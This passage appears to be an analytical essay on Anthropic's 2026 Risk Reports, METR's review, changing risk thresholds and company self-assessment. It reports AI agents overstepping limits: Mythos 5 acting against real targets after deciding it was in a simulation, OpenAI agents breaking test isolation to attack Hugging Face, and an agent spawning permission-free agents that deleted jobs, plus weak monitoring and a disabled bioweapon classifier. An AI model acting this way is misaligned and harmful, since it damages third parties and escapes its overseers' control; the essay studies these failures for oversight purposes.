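METR wrote that on the report's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of what it had learned since Opus 4.6 came out, including from its own tests and from the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field. The lack of reports is stronger than most evidence of this kind, because if anyone could have used Opus 4.6 to replace a whole research field's staff, somebody would probably have noticed within three months.

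In effect, METR judged that the rating was probably right under the fact standard, but that Anthropic's written argument did not support it. Evidence from April can show that a weak argument made in February had a correct conclusion, but it cannot make that argument stronger. Anthropic may also have had better evidence in February than it published, so a reviewer who applies the evidence standard should ask for that evidence before condemning the decision.

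METR published two versions of its review. The original covers the report as Anthropic first sent it, and the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* accounts for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text. METR finds the evidence inadequate in both versions. It recommends the original and explains the differences in an appendix.

If METR had kept only the updated version, a reader in 2030 might find criticism of a passage that no longer existed, or no trace of a mistake that Anthropic had since corrected. Readers need the original to judge what someone could have known in February about the quality of the argument, and the updated version to see whether Anthropic responded to criticism. Anthropic also revised its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, publishing one version on 7 April 2026 and another three days later with a list of the changes. Open corrections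 like this do little harm to the record as long as the first version survives.

### A safeguard that was off in February

Anthropic's second Risk Report appeared on 14 August. Accounts of its ratings differ, partly because some writers shortened February's "very low but not negligible" to "very low":

| Risk | February report | August report |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, later called misalignment | Very low but not negligible | Low |
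| Automated research | Very low | Low, according to ai.rud.is |
| Known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible | February's risk re-rated as low |
| New kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The second row is doubtful because ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the rating for automated research stayed at "low", but the February report rated it "very low". Either the rating went up or that account is wrong.

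The third row is unusual because Anthropic changed its rating of a period that was already over. Anthropic runs *classifiers*, programs that read a conversation and block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access. Someone had applied a setting meant for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the log of what the classifiers would have blocked. Anthropic wrote the February report while the classifiers were off, and had not considered these platforms in it.

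After finding the gap, Anthropic had another model search the old conversations. The model flagged 1,197 as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and most of the rest came from *red-teaming*, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the 62 from neither source, plus 30 random red-teaming conversations, and found no clear misuse.

This is reassuring about the 62 but less so about the red-teaming, where 378 conversations remained (1,197 − 757 − 62). If 34 of those had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 5% chance of missing them all. Anthropic says that someone planning an attack could probably have got a red-teaming job with one of its contractors, so a careful attacker would have hidden there. However, most of the conversations were short, and Anthropic thinks serious help with a weapon would take weeks of repeated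 questions.

The three standards lead to different judgments of the February rating. It probably passes under the belief standard, since nothing suggests that the people who wrote it knew the classifiers were off. However, knowledge is scattered across a company. Someone had applied the setting, and may not have realised what it did or that anyone was writing a risk report.

The rating looks weak under the evidence standard. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have ignored an explicit warning, as Grant, the heart patient, did. But the company had the conversations, controlled the setting and knew that it employed many outside workers to talk to its models. A list of everyone who could reach a model, with the safeguards on each route, would have exposed the problem. The missed route carried 133 million exchanges, which makes the oversight harder to excuse than missing an obscure route.

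Under the fact standard, the rating rested on a false premise because the safeguards were not what the report described. Nobody seems to have exploited the gap, but that doesn't make the rating right.

Anthropic raised its estimate of a past risk after an apparently harmless year because it had found a gap in its safeguards. Outcome bias would have pushed it towards saying that the gap couldn't have mattered much. Anthropic also concluded that other, unknown gaps were more likely than it had thought, which is a sensible inference from finding one.

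### Learning or outcome bias?

The change in the misalignment rating is harder to judge because it followed a series of alarming events. *Misalignment* here means a model acting in ways its developers and users would object to. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic raised this rating from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

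Some of the incidents were Anthropic's. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the first happened in April 2026, nobody noticed it for about three months, and Anthropic began checking its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In one case, the model Mythos 5 worked out that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then concluded that it was in a simulation.

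Another incident came from the UK's AI Security Institute. According to ai.rud.is, the institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times between 25 and 28 July, using models that had internet access and lacked their usual safeguards. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts when it published its report.

Reacting to these results was not simply outcome bias, because Anthropic learned from them how the models behave when a simulation turns out to be real, and that the company could miss such behaviour for months.

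The second discovery matters more to Anthropic's argument. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, finds that much of that argument relies on not having seen certain warning signs. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the signs were to be seen. Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance that its model has some dangerous tendency, and that monitoring would reveal such a tendency 95% of the time. After a period with no sign of it, the chance falls to 0.3%. If monitoring would reveal it only half the time, the chance falls only to 2.6%. So learning that the monitoring is poor can raise the estimated risk about tenfold, even if nobody has seen the dangerous tendency.

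There was reason to doubt the monitoring because, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's monitor sampled only 0.2% of the type of traffic on which the incidents occurred. At that rate, the chance of sampling even one of 100 separate actions would have been only 18%. But Anthropic chose the sampling rate and could have done this calculation in June. If the incidents only made people take a known weakness seriously, the new rating corrected an old mistake that Anthropic already had the evidence to correct.

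Anthropic wrote that it had chosen a rating of "low" because of increased uncertainty, although its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". The change makes sense if, like Ord and colleagues, we count the chance that the argument itself is flawed. Surprises of a kind that the argument did not predict make a flaw more likely, even if nobody has found it. This is a better reading than The Next Web's, which is that Anthropic had no new evidence.

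The blogger thezvi thinks "very low" was never a tenable rating for the total risk. Anthropic divides that risk into parts and rates one of them, the risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned, as "low", and the total can't be lower than any of its parts. On this view, Anthropic should have rated the total "low" even without any incidents, and what happened in July only prompted it to do so.

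On balance, the change in the rating mostly reflected what Anthropic had learned, although readers can't check whether its size was right. The incidents all happened after Anthropic gave the February rating, so using them to judge it would be hindsight, and they don't show that it was unreasonable at the time. The classifier gap can fairly be considered because it was already open in February.

The dates also make the August report hard to use as a record. Anthropic let disclosures made after the report's coverage date of 15 July raise the rating, but left out the model it released later in July. The policy allows this, but a future reviewer will have to remember that the rating dates from mid-August and most of the evidence from mid-July.

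### OpenAI before and after the Hugging Face breach

An attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, led Anthropic to search its transcripts. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI describes how its AI agents had probably carried out the attack on 11–13 July, while taking a test of hacking ability in which they were supposed to be isolated. METR investigated separately and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

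OpenAI had already published warnings about such abilities. In February it treated a new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as "High" risk in cybersecurity as a precaution. Under its framework, "High" means roughly that a model could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or find serious flaws for an attacker to exploit. The breach supports that assessment of its models' abilities.

OpenAI's "High" rating described the model's ability, and was mainly a guide to protecting the public from people who might misuse it. It did not include a probability that agents would break out of one of OpenAI's own tests. So nobody can tell from the breach whether OpenAI had estimated that risk badly, and the rating doesn't prove that OpenAI knew what would happen. It is more useful to ask whether anybody had assessed the test itself, including its isolation from the internet, before starting it.

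The August report is much more specific about how the attack happened because by then it was clear which details mattered, but it is not a record of what OpenAI believed in early July. The agents' logs are better evidence for a reviewer who wants to avoid hindsight, because they date from before anyone had a reason to explain the attack. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. A reviewer can use them to learn what the agents did and when someone could have noticed, but not what OpenAI's staff expected.

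thezvi draws a lesson for Anthropic's reports too. Much of the damage in OpenAI's case was incidental to what the agents were trying to do, whereas Anthropic's August assessment concentrates on models that cause harm on purpose and excludes honest mistakes. In February, Anthropic had explicitly included "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". If the category has become narrower, the rise from "very low" to "low" understates how much Anthropic's view has changed.

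### "Low", "very low" and "very low, but higher"

Anthropic rates risks in terms such as "very low" and "low", and thezvi complains that no strict definition separates the two. The terms are as open to interpretation as the Joint Chiefs' "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs. Risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 could both be called "very low", but for a weapon that would kill 10 million people, the first means 100 expected deaths and the second means 10,000.

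Verbal ratings also hide changes. In April, Anthropic judged the risk from Mythos Preview to be higher than before, but the main label was still "very low".

Combining the words is harder still. In the August report, Anthropic treats each kind of misalignment as the product of how likely it is, how much harm it would do and how much of the harm would get past the safeguards. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* collects the ratings for these factors:

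| Misalignment | Likelihood | Harm if it occurs | Share of harm not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of a kind already seen | High | Low | Low |
| Unseen, in a wide range of situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unseen, only in particular situations | Low, together with harm | Low, together with likelihood | Low |

Suppose "high" in the first row means near certainty. If each "low" means a tenth, the product is one hundredth of a full catastrophe. If each means a thousandth, the product is one millionth. Splitting the risk into factors makes the argument much easier to criticise, since a reader can say which factor looks wrong, but it doesn't produce an estimate that anyone could test.

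A number might not help much with sabotage, however. Anthropic has in mind an action that substantially raises the odds of a later catastrophe, such as a subtle change to how the company trains its next model. Such an action could go unnoticed, so nobody could check Anthropic's calibration, and an invented figure could acquire the same false authority as Compton's three in a million. For the weapons categories, the event is at least recognisable, and readers would learn more from a rough range than from "low". The law may discourage developers from publishing a range, because a developer that published "1 in 10,000" could later have to defend the figure as reasonable, and "low" is easier to defend.

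### Thresholds that change between reports

Anthropic's thresholds are more definite than its ratings, but it has reworded two of them since February. In the February policy, the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors such as expert-backed teams. Since May, it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so that a well-funded team would no longer need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

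According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote in August that its models may give such actors significant help but do not meet the new threshold. They might have met the old one, but this isn't certain because the old one required more damage. In February Anthropic was concerned with harm "far beyond" that of COVID-19, while comparable harm is now enough. The Next Web mentions the other change but not this one.

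The threshold for automated AI research has moved further:

| Policy | When a model crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | It could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| July 2026 | It could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further |

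Anthropic says the new weapons wording is meant to match the danger it actually has in mind. For research, readers had been unsure whether "two years in one" meant faster progress or more productive researchers, and Anthropic explained in April that it meant progress. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it by as much, leaving overall progress steady. Its reason was that the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, which it admits has been hard to define.

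These are good reasons, but the timing is awkward because the July wording took effect a week before the August report's coverage date, when Anthropic already knew a lot about the models it was about to assess. Kent proposed setting limits well in advance to avoid the doubt this kind of timing creates. thezvi accepts that companies must sometimes relax a rule, since otherwise they would never dare to write a strict one. But he expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold, and he wants changes made in response to a pending case to require much stronger justification.

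Anthropic keeps its old policies online with a list of changes, so a reviewer can apply February's wording to August's models. It would be simpler if each report included this comparison whenever a threshold had changed since the previous report.

The August report also contains a better kind of threshold. Anthropic tested whether its models could find the causes of technical problems that its staff had already solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview could handle reliably. According to thezvi, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. It published that figure before any of its models had reached it, so later readers can check whether Anthropic has changed it.

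### Companies that assess themselves

Anthropic's experts write its Risk Reports, and its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve them. This is sensible partly because Anthropic's staff know its models and safeguards better than anyone outside does, and the Nimrod safety case suffered from leaving out people with such knowledge. Anthropic also points out that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for external review of such reports, and calls its arrangements an experiment.

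AI developers still have an interest in how their own risks are rated. A high rating could delay a product, and the company that benefits from continuing also decides whether the benefits justify the risk. Outside reviews reduce this problem, as METR's did. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could ask for a review of the August report but had not done so.

Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to review the draft section. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The model's review, produced in 24 minutes, described the section as candid and largely faithful. But it criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and criticised Anthropic for completely redacting an incident that the model rated among the most informative. The review also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed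 about raising the misalignment rating. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair, but did not have time to rewrite the section.

Mythos 5 is a Claude model and so is hardly an independent judge of Claude models, as it noted in its review. If it were misaligned in the way the report describes as unlikely, its review would be worth little. Its criticisms are still useful because an employee or outside reviewer with access to the same files can check them.

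The company also decides which risks to rate. Cyberattacks are not among the categories, although they were the main reason for the changes in August. The LessWrong post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* proposes that every report include a section called "Risks Not Considered", with the reason for each omission. This section would take little work to write, and it might have helped with the classifier gap. Someone listing which ways of accessing a model the February report did not cover might have remembered the contractors.

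Self-assessment also depends on logs that the company may not have. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and old instructions led it to start further agents with their permission checks turned off. One of these deleted many other jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but monitoring did not cover any of the agents, so Anthropic has no record to check.
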